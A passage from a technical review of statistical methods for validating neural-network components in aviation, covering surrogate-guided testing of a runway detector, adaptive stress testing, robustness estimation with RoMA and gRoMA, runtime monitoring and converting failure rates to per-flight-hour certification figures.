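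Suppose the detector finds the runway from 1 nautical mile away and misses it from 3. With *ε* = 0.01, the surrogate predicts a failure probability of 11 per cent at 1.5 miles, 50 per cent at 2 and 89 per cent at 2.5. The formula for the variance doesn't include **z**, so the uncertainty depends only on where the engineers have tested, not on the results. Two areas tested in the same pattern therefore get the same uncertainty, even if every test passed in one and passes and failures alternated in the other.

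### Three rules for picking a test

Each round consists of three tests, each chosen with a different acquisition rule. Let *g*(*x*) again be the probability density of *x* in the operational profile, and let *t* be the round number.

The first rule explores. It picks the condition that maximises

*σ*(*x*) *g*(*x*)^(1/*αt*),

which favours conditions that are both uncertain and common. The constant *α* sets how quickly the profile loses its influence. If *α* is 1, a condition with a hundredth of another's density counts for a hundredth as much in round 1, 63 per cent as much in round 10 and 95 per cent as much in round 100. Later rounds therefore spread into conditions that hardly ever occur.

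The second rule refines the boundary between passes and failures. It maximises

[*f̂*(*x*)(1 − *f̂*(*x*)) + *λσ*(*x*)] *g*(*x*)^(1/*αt*),

with *λ* = 0.1. The product *f̂*(1 − *f̂*) is largest, at 0.25, where the surrogate gives even odds of failure. In the example with two tests, and leaving the profile aside, the rule would pick 2 miles. If the detector passed there, the next test would be at 2.5 miles, and each further test would halve the stretch that contains the boundary. Ten tests would narrow it from 2 miles to about 4 metres, which would take about 2,000 tests placed at random. But if the detector also failed in a narrow band around 1.3 miles, this rule would probably never look there.

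The third rule samples likely failures. It adds a margin for uncertainty to the prediction, giving *u*(*x*) = *f̂*(*x*) + *λσ*(*x*). It then draws a condition at random from the region where *u*(*x*) is at least one half, with a density proportional to *u*(*x*)*g*(*x*). This approximates the ideal distribution for importance sampling. If *u*(*x*) is below one half everywhere, the density is proportional to *u*(*x*) instead.

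The engineers run the three tests, add the results to the data and refit the surrogate. Refitting time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests make each refit take about a thousand times as long.

### From the surrogate to a failure probability

After the last round, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the conditions. It counts a grid point as a failure if *f̂* is at least one half there, and adds up the profile density of those points:

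*p̂* = Σ *g*(*xᵢ*) **1**[*f̂*(*xᵢ*) ≥ ½] / Σ *g*(*xᵢ*).

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The calculation takes 250,000 predictions from the surrogate but no further runs of the detector.

This procedure is for deterministic systems, which always give the same result under the same conditions, as a frozen network does for a given image. It produces no confidence interval. It counts a grid point with a predicted failure probability of 0.51 as a certain failure and one with 0.49 as a certain success, so the result doesn't reflect the surrogate's uncertainty.

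For systems whose failures are partly random, the method instead weights the real test results, as in importance sampling, and calculates a 99 per cent interval from their variance. Moss and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that moves along a line with only a noisy view of its position and must decide when to stop. The agent failed to stop in 0.041 per cent of 100,000 ordinary simulations, compared with about 9 per cent of the tests chosen by the method.

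### Problems with known answers

Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so the researchers first tried their rules on three artificial problems with exact answers. They compared the rules with four ways of choosing test conditions without using earlier results: a regular grid, uniform random points, and two designs that cover a space more evenly than random points. All five approaches used 999 tests and the same kind of surrogate.

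| Failure regions | Error, three rules | Error, spread tests | Tests that failed, three rules | Tests that failed, spread tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, shaped like the runway detector's | 0.7% | 26–58% | 59% | 33–34% |
| Two squares | 0.7% | 17–27% | 48% | 4–5% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.1% | 0.3–10% | 46% | 4–6% |

The errors are relative to the true failure probability. On the first problem, the surrogates fitted to spread-out tests classified more than 99 per cent of the area correctly but misestimated the failure probability by at least a quarter, because the areas they misclassified had enough probability under the profile to affect the estimate. Plain random sampling from the profile found no failures on this problem in 252,500 tests.

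These results are impressive, but the problems suit the method because each has two inputs and a few large failure regions with clean edges. The researchers also based the first problem on the shape of the failures they had observed in the runway detector, so it can't be used to check whether the detector has failures of another shape.

They then removed rules one or two at a time. This *ablation study* used the problem with two squares, 90 tests per run and five repetitions.

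| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4.4% |
| Refine boundary | 41% | 93.7% |
| Sample failures | 71% | 21.7% |
| Explore and refine | 19% | 18.5% |
| Refine and sample | 44% | 24.8% |
| Explore and sample | 32% | 10.1% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement did badly on its own because it can concentrate its tests on the edge of one square and miss the other. Exploration alone came close to the full method. With only five repetitions, the difference between 4.4 and 3.6 per cent could easily be chance, especially as adding only one of the other rules to exploration made the estimate worse, while adding both made it slightly better.

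The full method found about 27 failures in 90 tests, compared with 4 for exploration alone, and its most probable failure was eight times as likely to occur as the most probable one found by exploration. So the second and third rules seem to help developers more than they help the estimate. However, exploration gives priority to common conditions, so it is not the same as spreading tests evenly.

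### The runway detector study

The tests of the detector varied the angle of the glide path from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The flight simulator X-Plane turned each pair of values into a camera image, and a test failed if the network did not detect the runway. The assumed profile used a bell curve for the angle, centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the upper half of a bell curve for the distance, starting at zero with a standard deviation of 1 mile.

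After 333 rounds, or 999 simulated approaches, the method had found 571 failures in several separate regions. Its estimate of the failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ and had settled after just over 400 tests. Random testing under the same profile would have produced about 6 failures in 999 tests. The most probable failure the method found had roughly a thirtieth of the probability density of the most common conditions.

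The raw failure rate of 57 per cent is about a hundred times the estimate of 0.58 per cent because most of the failures occurred in unusual conditions. For example, a glide path of 6 degrees is six standard deviations from the centre of the profile. The density at that angle is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of its peak, so failures there contribute practically nothing to the estimate.

Each test used a single image from one point on an approach, so the result of 5.8 × 10⁻³, nearly six times the invented limit of 10⁻³, is not the failure probability for a whole approach. Suppose the detector always failed beyond a certain distance and never failed closer in. Under the assumed profile, that distance would have to be about 2.76 miles to give 5.8 × 10⁻³. At 140 knots, every approach from 4 miles out would then begin with about half a minute without a detection. The failure probability per approach could be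 0 or 1, depending on how long a miss must last to count as a failure.

Durand and colleagues describe how the method would fit into a certification argument. They report the same estimate, 5.8 × 10⁻³, after stopping at 33 rounds, and compare it with their illustrative requirement of 10⁻⁴ per approach. However, they used a different profile, with standard deviations of 0.3 degrees for the angle and 1.5 miles for the distance. If the detector failed only beyond 2.76 miles, this profile would give a failure probability of about 6 per cent, ten times the first estimate. The two papers therefore probably agree by coincidence or because a figure was reused, and their agreement doesn't confirm the estimate.

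The paper suggests that an applicant could meet the requirement by switching the detector on only within 2 miles of the runway. That would remove the failures the surrogate found farther out, but 99 tests are weak evidence that almost none remain closer in. The failure-free rule would require about 30,000 random tests to support a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁴.

### Errors that the surrogate can hide

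Near the centre of the profile, a patch 0.04 degrees high and 0.04 nautical miles (about 74 metres) long has a probability of 10⁻³, although it covers only about one part in 15,000 of the area that the surrogate has to map. If the detector failed throughout that patch and the surrogate predicted success, the error would equal the entire invented limit. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, the grid is too coarse, because a single grid point near the centre has a weight of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and two wrong points there are enough to exceed the limit.

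Whether such patches exist depends on how smoothly the network behaves. Durand and colleagues call local instability a major failure mode of machine learning models. In a locally unstable network, a small change in the input greatly changes the output. A surrogate that assumes neighbouring conditions have similar results is least reliable for such a network.

The study also varied only two conditions. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll, time of day, weather and different airports, but the grid would soon become too large. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed profile. To check the simulator, the researchers would fly some of the tested conditions that are safe to fly and compare the results with the simulator's.

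Engineers in other fields use similar surrogates to calculate the reliability of structures and machines, and some of their recent work addresses these gaps. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) replaces the grid with ten million random draws, which the surrogate classifies, and reports how uncertain the failure probability is because of the surrogate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to guide importance sampling. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) adds conformal certification. Conformal methods set a margin of error from a model's mistakes on data held back from fitting.

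All three papers model a graded measure of performance that crosses zero at failure, so each test gives more information than a pass or fail result would. For the runway detector, this measure could be the network's confidence in its detection. An interval calculated from the surrogate's own uncertainty would still be too narrow if the covariance function made the surrogate too smooth.

### The FAA project

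Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Xwing was using their method, alongside the usual DO-178C procedures, to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Xwing submitted a certification plan to the FAA in April 2023, according to FlightGlobal. According to GovConWire's *Joby Expands Autonomous Flight Capabilities With Xwing Autonomy Division Acquisition*, Xwing was the first company to receive an official FAA project designation for certifying a large uncrewed aircraft.

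Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy business in 2024 and continued flying its converted Cessna Caravan. The aircraft took part in a US Air Force exercise in July 2025 (Clouse, 2025, *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*). In September 2026 it flew 3,199 miles across the United States, with several stops. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* says that the system grew out of Xwing's and that the tour would gather data for future integration into FAA-controlled airspace.

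No public record appears to exist of the FAA certifying the system, or of it accepting or rejecting evidence from Bayesian Safety Validation. Joby counts more than 400 flights with the system, but these can't replace that evidence. Even if a runway detector had worked on 400 randomly drawn approaches without a miss, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability would still be about 7.5 × 10⁻³.

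### Mapping safe conditions with SYSAI

NASA's SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) also uses a surrogate to choose tests, but its main output is a map of where a system is safe. The surrogate is a collection of *dynamic trees*. Each tree divides the conditions into regions, fits a simple model in each region and changes as new results arrive. Differences between the trees indicate how uncertain the prediction is. The acquisition rule favours conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and SYSAI then describes that boundary with geometric shapes that an engineer can understand.

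He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, applied it to a system that steers an aircraft along a runway's centreline. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple controller steers using these two estimates. The researchers ran the whole system in X-Plane and judged each run by the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline, so a brief error by the network counted only if it sent the aircraft off course.

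They then simulated camera faults. In one experiment, SYSAI varied image brightness and contrast, and in most of the failed runs the aircraft veered left and rolled onto the grass. In another, it placed a black square ten pixels wide on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but near the horizon or the front wheel it badly disrupted the steering.

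Time of day affected performance even in clear weather. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m., and the system worked well until about 1 p.m. After that, the wing cast a shadow on the runway and the success rate fell sharply. This kind of failure would not appear in a study that varied only the angle and distance of an approach.

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call a failure *spurious* if it results from an invalid or unrealistic input rather than a fault in the system, as when a simulated aircraft failed because it ran out of fuel at the start of the runway. In their tests of an autopilot that had to climb to a set altitude, failures occurred when the pilot pointed the nose steeply down with hardly any throttle. They used surrogates to predict many test results without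 running the tests, then derived simple rules describing the failures for an expert to check. The rules predicted failures with an average accuracy of 83 per cent, which is high enough to reveal a bad test set but far too low to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻³.

The later paper *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) used SYSAI to compare two networks for the centreline system. Each network was more accurate than the other at some positions relative to the centreline, but the aircraft taxied satisfactorily with either because the controller tolerated the errors. The paper proposes giving the map to an onboard monitor, which would switch to whichever network works better in the current conditions or to a conventional backup. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so 999 runs would take about 50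 hours on one computer.

SYSAI's maps don't account for how often each condition occurs, so they don't give a failure probability. Engineers could calculate one from the success rates at different times of day if they knew how many taxi runs take place in each hour and had drawn the other conditions for that hour at random.

### Searching for likely failures and for varied ones

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure of a system that acts over time. In a simulation of two aircraft, for example, the random events include sensor errors and pilots' reactions. At each step, a search program influences these events and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of their probability. The program is penalized if the run ends without a failure. The rewards for the steps add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the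 most probable one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the FAA's new collision avoidance system. The researchers searched encounters involving two or three aircraft for near collisions, compared the new system's behaviour with that of its predecessor, TCAS, and reported their findings to the development team. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search program chooses the seeds for the simulator's random number generators rather than controlling the aircraft directly.

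The first search programs built a tree of possible choices and explored its promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) instead trained a neural network to make the choices. With less computation, it found failures of a self-driving car that were more probable. Durand and colleagues note that nobody had extended adaptive stress testing to networks that process single images. The method could still test a runway detector over a whole simulated approach, for example by looking for the most probable sequence of gusts and haze that makes the detector lose track of the runway.

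Even when developers have found the most probable failure, they know little about the total failure probability. If that failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total could be 10⁻⁹ if there are no others, or 10⁻³ with a million equally probable failures. Developers can still use the finding to decide what to repair first.

BayesWarp, which Duan, Che and Yang (2026) introduced in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, searches for many different failures instead. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and identifies the parts that most influenced the answer. It then changes the brightness of those parts using a grid of at most four by four cells, so the surrogate has to learn the effect of only a few numbers rather than of every pixel. The surrogate is a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data with a limited number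 of points to avoid the steep growth in computing time.

The acquisition rule picks the change with the highest value of *μ* + *κσ*. Here *μ* is the surrogate's prediction of how close the network is to switching to a chosen wrong answer, *σ* is the uncertainty of that prediction, and *κ* is 1. After a fixed number of attempts, BayesWarp targets a different wrong answer, which prevents it from finding the same mistake repeatedly.

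Duan and colleagues tested six networks with 100 starting images for each of three datasets and allowed 10,000 changes per image. For each network, the best version of BayesWarp found 1.15 to 2.3 times as many failures as the better of two rival methods. Retraining on these failures improved the networks. But a failure here means only that the network's answer differed from its answer to the original image. BayesWarp also uses no operational profile, so its results do not give a failure probability.

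### Turning a search into a numerical claim

The outputs of these methods differ in how much work remains before they can support a claim about the failure probability.

| Output | Use to developers | What a numerical claim would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that change the answer (BayesWarp) | Examples for retraining | A separate random test |
| Most probable failure (adaptive stress testing, Bayesian Safety Validation) | Shows what to repair first | A separate random test |
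| Map of safe conditions (SYSAI, Bayesian Safety Validation) | Suggests where to restrict use | A profile, and new random tests to check the map |
| Failure probability from the surrogate (Bayesian Safety Validation) | Shows roughly how far the network is from its requirement | New random tests to look for failures that the surrogate missed |

The last two rows need fewer new tests than one might expect. Suppose the engineers freeze the surrogate and then draw new approaches from the profile. Every failure is either in the region where the surrogate predicts failure or outside it, so

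*p* ≤ *p̂* + *r*,

where *p̂* is the probability of the predicted failure region and *r* is the probability of a failure outside it. If the profile is correct, the engineers can calculate *p̂* as precisely as they like without testing the detector. They need random tests only to put an upper limit on *r*.

If *p̂* is 5 × 10⁻⁴, for example, *r* must also be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ to meet the limit of 10⁻³. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 5,990 approaches without an unpredicted failure. A detector whose failures all lie in the predicted region is certain to pass, whereas an ordinary random test needs about 31,500 approaches to give a detector with the same failure probability a 95 per cent chance of passing. Using the surrogate therefore saves about four-fifths of the tests, provided that the predicted region contains practically all the failures. If some lie outside it, the new tests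 are likely to reveal them and the claim may fail, but the chance of accepting an inadequate detector remains at most 5 per cent.

The surrogate doesn't reduce the number of tests needed for a nearly perfect detector. Even if it predicts no failures, the engineers still need the usual 2,995 new approaches, and they have to repeat the check after retraining. To keep the test independent, Durand and colleagues would tell the developers only the general characteristics of the failures and withhold the failing images.

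## Measuring how often small random disturbances cause an error

Noise in the camera, a scratch on the lens or a fault in the data link can slightly alter an image without moving the runway in it. Engineers may therefore want to know how likely a small random disturbance is to change the network's answer for a given image, which is a narrower question than how often the detector fails in service. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed measuring robustness by this kind of probability, because they thought practical networks were unlikely to withstand every disturbance an adversary could choose. Webb and colleagues estimate it by multilevel splitting, which takes millions of runs of the network. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) takes only about a thousand runs per image, because it fits a curve to the network's scores and calculates the failure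 probability from that curve.

### From scores to a probability

A classifier usually gives every possible label a confidence score between 0 and 1 and chooses the label with the highest score. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) take one image and let each number in it change by at most *ε*. They estimate the probability that the altered image gets a different label with a score of at least *δ*. They set *δ* at 0.6 because they argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when the score is low, so only confident errors matter.

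An error here is an answer that differs from the network's answer to the original image. RoMA therefore measures only whether answers are stable, so a runway detector that misses the runway in the original and in every altered copy gets a perfect result, even though all its answers are wrong.

The engineers first make, say, 1,000 randomly altered copies and run the network on each. From each run they record the highest score of any label other than the original one. A statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, the engineers apply the *Box–Cox transformation*, which replaces each score *h* with

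(*h*^λ − 1)/λ, or ln *h* if λ = 0.

Software picks the value of λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve, and the engineers repeat the test. If the scores fail again, RoMA gives no result. If they pass, the engineers calculate how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean,

*z* = (*δ* − mean)/(standard deviation),

with *δ* transformed in the same way as the scores. The failure probability is the area under the bell curve beyond *z*.

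Levy and Katz give two examples, each with 10,000 altered copies of one photograph. In the first, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability is about 4 per cent. In the second, after a transformation with λ = 0.534, the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about one in 10,000. About 400 copies in the first example should have crossed the threshold, so the engineers could count them and would hardly need a curve. In the second, they would expect only about one copy to cross it.

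### The part of the curve without data

Suppose 1,000 altered images give scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and the area under a normal curve beyond it is about 10⁻⁹. This figure is per disturbance of one image, whereas the FAA's limit for catastrophic conditions, also about 10⁻⁹, is per flight hour.

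The highest of 1,000 such scores is typically about 0.36, so no altered image came close to failing. Without assuming a bell curve, 1,000 tests with no failures support only an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻³ on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence. The remaining factor of three million comes from assuming that the scores still follow the bell curve from 0.36 to 0.5, where there are no data.

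The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The three distributions below all have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and correspond to Box–Cox transformations with λ equal to 1, ½ and 0.

| What follows a bell curve | Probability of a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| The score | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Its square root | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Its logarithm | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

A thousand scores would usually show which of these shapes fits best near the middle, but not whether that shape continues as far as the threshold. Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation measured from 1,000 of them could easily be 4 per cent too high or too low. That error alone could put the result anywhere from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4 × 10⁻⁹, and RoMA gives no interval to reflect this uncertainty.

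A rare failure of a different kind would distort the estimate more. Suppose one disturbance in 2,000 breaks up the edge of the runway in the image and gives the wrong answer a score of 0.9. The true failure probability is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁴, but a sample of 1,000 altered images has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such case. The scores in that sample could follow a bell curve perfectly, and RoMA would return 10⁻⁹, which is half a million times too low.

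*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) uses the statistics of unusually large values to estimate how often a network's error exceeds a high level. It does not assume that the errors as a whole follow a bell curve, but it still extrapolates from the sampled errors. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) estimates an upper bound on a network's mean squared error under noise of a given size. That could suit a network that outputs a position, but a network with a small average error can still occasionally make a large one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) avoids extrapolation by counting changed answers and applying an exact binomial test.

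Counting failures is often fast enough. In one experiment, Levy and Katz ran ten million altered images in 37 minutes, or about 4,500 a second. At that speed, a test of one image that finds no failures can support a limit of 10⁻³ at 95 per cent confidence in less than a second, 10⁻⁶ in 11 minutes and 10⁻⁹ in about eight days. Using the curve saves much time only for the strictest limits, where the result depends most on the assumed tail.

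### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

That experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Only 1,282 of its 10,000 test images produced scores that followed a bell curve without a transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave a result for 90.48 per cent of the images. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61 per cent for trucks to 2.89 per cent for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set different limits for different categories, for example a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs. In another experiment, which varied the size of the disturbance, RoMA gave a result in 82 per cent of cases.

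Levy and Katz consider the normality test a safeguard, because RoMA stops instead of giving an unreliable figure. They say engineers can sometimes respond to a failed test by taking a larger sample or choosing another image, but neither remedy is convincing. A larger sample makes the test better at detecting departures from a bell curve, so it should help only if the first rejection was due to chance. Choosing another image leaves out images with unusual scores, and the network may be least reliable on those.

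Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, tested a language model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. They simulated typing errors by replacing single characters, with 500 variations of each of 500 sentences. The scores again did not follow a bell curve, even after the transformation. They calculated the robustness anyway, then checked it by trying every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences.

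| Version of the model | Estimate from the sample | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-performing | 94.44% | 94.61% |
| Final | 93.94% | 93.84% |

They answer the objection by saying that the estimates can still be informative without the formal guarantee. That is fair for a failure rate of about 6 per cent, because a sample of 250,000 variations contains thousands of errors. But their answer doesn't show that the method would work for a failure that never appears in the sample.

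### Checks against exact counts

They also compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023). Exact Count uses a formal verifier to check whether a range of inputs contains any that violate a property and any that satisfy it. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the range in half and checks each half the same way. Eventually every part either entirely satisfies or entirely violates the property, and the total size of the violating parts gives the exact failure rate.

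| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA | Time, Exact Count | Time, RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 min | 8 min |
| Two inputs, second | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 min | 8 min |
| Two inputs, third | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 min | 8 min |
| Five inputs, first | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 min | 8 min |
| Five inputs, second | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 min | 8 min |
| Five inputs, third | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 min | 7 min |

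The results agree to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks generated at random, although RoMA was slower on two of them. Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours on all five of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks that Levy, Ashrov and Katz tried, but Levy and Perl describe the comparison as if the agreement extended to those networks.

RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes on each of the five networks and gave failure rates between 0.8 and 2.8 per cent. Marzari and colleagues had used an approximate method to calculate intervals with at least 99 per cent confidence for the same networks and property. Every interval contains RoMA's figure, which indirectly supports RoMA's results, but the intervals are wide. For the network on which RoMA gave 0.82 per cent, the interval runs from 0.45 to 5.01 per cent.

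These comparisons show that RoMA works when failures are common, but counting failures also works in that case. With 10,000 random inputs, a count would come within one percentage point of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, even in the worst case. But an error of that size is ten times the runway detector's limit of 10⁻³. Nobody has yet compared RoMA with an exact count for a failure probability near 10⁻⁹.

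### Averaging over a category

An authority would want a figure for more than one image. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) draw images at random from a category, such as aeroplanes, and discard any that the network misclassifies. They run RoMA on the rest and average the results. They also change the definition of a failure to include any disturbance that moves the category's score by 0.07 or more, even if the label stays the same.

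The gRoMA test used a network with about 800,000 parameters and 100 images per category, and took less than 21 minutes per category. The failure probability ranged from 0.09 per cent for aeroplanes, where every picture showed an Airbus A320, to 0.48 per cent for cats and ships. However, the network also misclassified 6.3 per cent of undisturbed test images. gRoMA discards such images, so its result leaves out errors that may make up most of the failure probability.

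Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of less than 0.16 per cent that the average for ships, the worst case, was wrong by more than 5 percentage points. This tolerance is fifty times the runway detector's limit, so the result could not show that a detector meets that limit.

gRoMA gets small error probabilities by assuming that the robustness of every image lies within five standard deviations of the average, and it measures that standard deviation on the same 100 images. If robustness can instead lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound for 100 images and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and reaching 95 per cent confidence would take 738 images.

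Suppose disturbances always cause a failure on 6 per cent of a category's images and never on the others. About one in 500 samples of 100 images would contain none of the images that fail. gRoMA would then estimate a failure probability of zero, and because the results wouldn't vary between images, the estimate would appear to have no chance of error. Running a thousand disturbances per image wouldn't help, because the sample would still contain only 100 independently chosen images.

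### Flagging single answers for review

DEM (DNN Enable Monitor; Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) checks individual answers while the network is in use. For each new image, it makes 1,000 altered copies and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count is high enough, it accepts the answer. Otherwise it passes the image to a person. This method needs no fitted curve, but it needs a suitable disturbance size and threshold for each category. The researchers chose these by comparing ordinary images with images that an attack program had altered to cause errors.

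On two networks, DEM flagged 86 to 99 per cent of the attacked images, depending on the category, while an earlier detector, LID, flagged 30 to 57 per cent. But DEM also flagged correct answers, from 1 per cent of those for frogs on one network to about half of those for cats on both. The researchers write that the results as a whole "do not meet the aerospace certification standards". They also tried a version with two thresholds, which accepts high counts, rejects low ones and leaves only those in between for a person to check.

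A pilot on final approach would have little time to check flagged images, especially if half the false alarms resembled those for cats. DEM may also overlook the runway detector's ordinary mistakes. The tests excluded images that the network misclassified without an attack, so the results apply only to attacks. If thick haze prevents the network from detecting the runway, the network will probably miss it in the altered copies too. Nearly all 1,000 answers would then agree, and DEM would not flag the error.

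### A certificate based on a published limit

Under Levy and Perl's April 2026 proposal, an authority would set a public limit and the range of disturbances that a system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility, and argue that engineers cannot make that decision alone. Developers would then use RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound for their network, and the system would pass only if that bound was no higher than the limit.

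Their example, the emergency braking camera in a car, adds a way to divide the limit between several kinds of disturbance. If disturbance *i* has a share *ωᵢ* of operation and causes a failure with probability *Pᵢ* when it occurs, the total is approximately

*P* ≈ Σ *ωᵢPᵢ*.

The three disturbances are glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The noise is always present, so its share is 1. If the camera fails its test, the developer identifies which disturbance caused the failure, retrains the network and tests again. Levy and Perl give no measured values, but an invented budget for the runway detector shows how the method would work.

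| Disturbance | Share of approaches | Permitted failure probability when present | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Glare | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Scratched lens | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | | 10⁻³ |

This budget gives developers a separate target for each disturbance, but it leaves none of the limit for runways that the detector misses with a clean camera. Those misses, mostly in haze and snow, already occur on 1.19 × 10⁻³ of approaches. The budget also requires a realistic model of each disturbance. Glare and scratches change many neighbouring pixels together, unlike the small uniform random changes that Levy and Katz used by default.

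The tools are the weak part of the proposal. The braking camera's limit is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and gRoMA's tolerance of 5 percentage points is 50 million times that number, before converting between hours and images. If the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl would either test every possible input, which is impossible for a camera, or narrow the range of disturbances until the scores do follow one. The certificate would then cover only a range chosen to suit the statistical method, which could leave out disturbances the car will meet, such as glare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that industry has not yet adopted the tools, and call for research into methods that require no assumption about the distribution.

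An authority could keep the public limit and replace the fitted curve with a count of failures. Each test would use a newly drawn, labelled image with a newly drawn disturbance, so the count would also include ordinary misses. For a limit of 10⁻³ per image, 2,995 tests without a failure would be enough to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the network meets the limit. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, the developer would need about three billion.

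## From a component's failure rate to a figure per flight hour

The FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to a catastrophic failure condition of the aircraft, not to each part that contributes to it. Engineers relate part failures to that condition with a *fault tree*, a diagram with the condition at the top and the events that could cause it below. They add the probabilities of events that could each cause the condition alone, and multiply the probabilities of events that must occur together to cause it.

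In a hypothetical example, an aircraft lands by satellite navigation and uses the runway detector as a check. On one approach in 100,000, the satellite position is wrong and no warning appears. The detector would normally expose the error, but it misses one runway in 1,000. The pilot, looking out of the window, overlooks the error one time in ten. All three fail together on 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁹ of approaches. With one approach per two-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the limit for a catastrophic condition even though the detector fails once in 1,000 approaches.

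This multiplication is valid only if each factor is the probability of that event given that the others have happened. The detector mostly misses runways in haze and snow, when the pilot can't see much either. A pilot who is right nine times in ten on average may still overlook the problem nine times in ten on those approaches. The result would then be 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is too high even with the factor of three that the FAA tolerates.

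Durand and colleagues write that safety is "an emergent system property, not a component property", and their illustrative hazard analysis sets separate limits for different failures during a landing. Losing the aircraft's heading is catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, and losing the height above ground is hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. A missed runway may occur on one approach in 10,000, because the aircraft has other ways to find its position.

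### Images, approaches and flight hours

Engineers convert a failure rate per approach into a rate per flight hour by dividing it by the average flight length in hours, assuming one approach per flight. A failure probability of 10⁻³ per approach is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour if flights average two hours and 3 × 10⁻³ if they average twenty minutes. The limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach would match the FAA's ceiling for major conditions, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, only if the average flight lasted ten hours.

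Starting from single images is harder. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, gives formulas for a network that produces *f* outputs a second and so *N* = 3,600*f* an hour. Let *p* be the probability that one output is wrong. If a single wrong output causes a failure, the failure probability per hour is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

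If it takes *k* wrong outputs in a row, the thesis uses (*N*/*k*)*p*ᵏ. If it takes *m* wrong outputs within a time window, the thesis calculates the binomial probability for one window and multiplies it by *N*.

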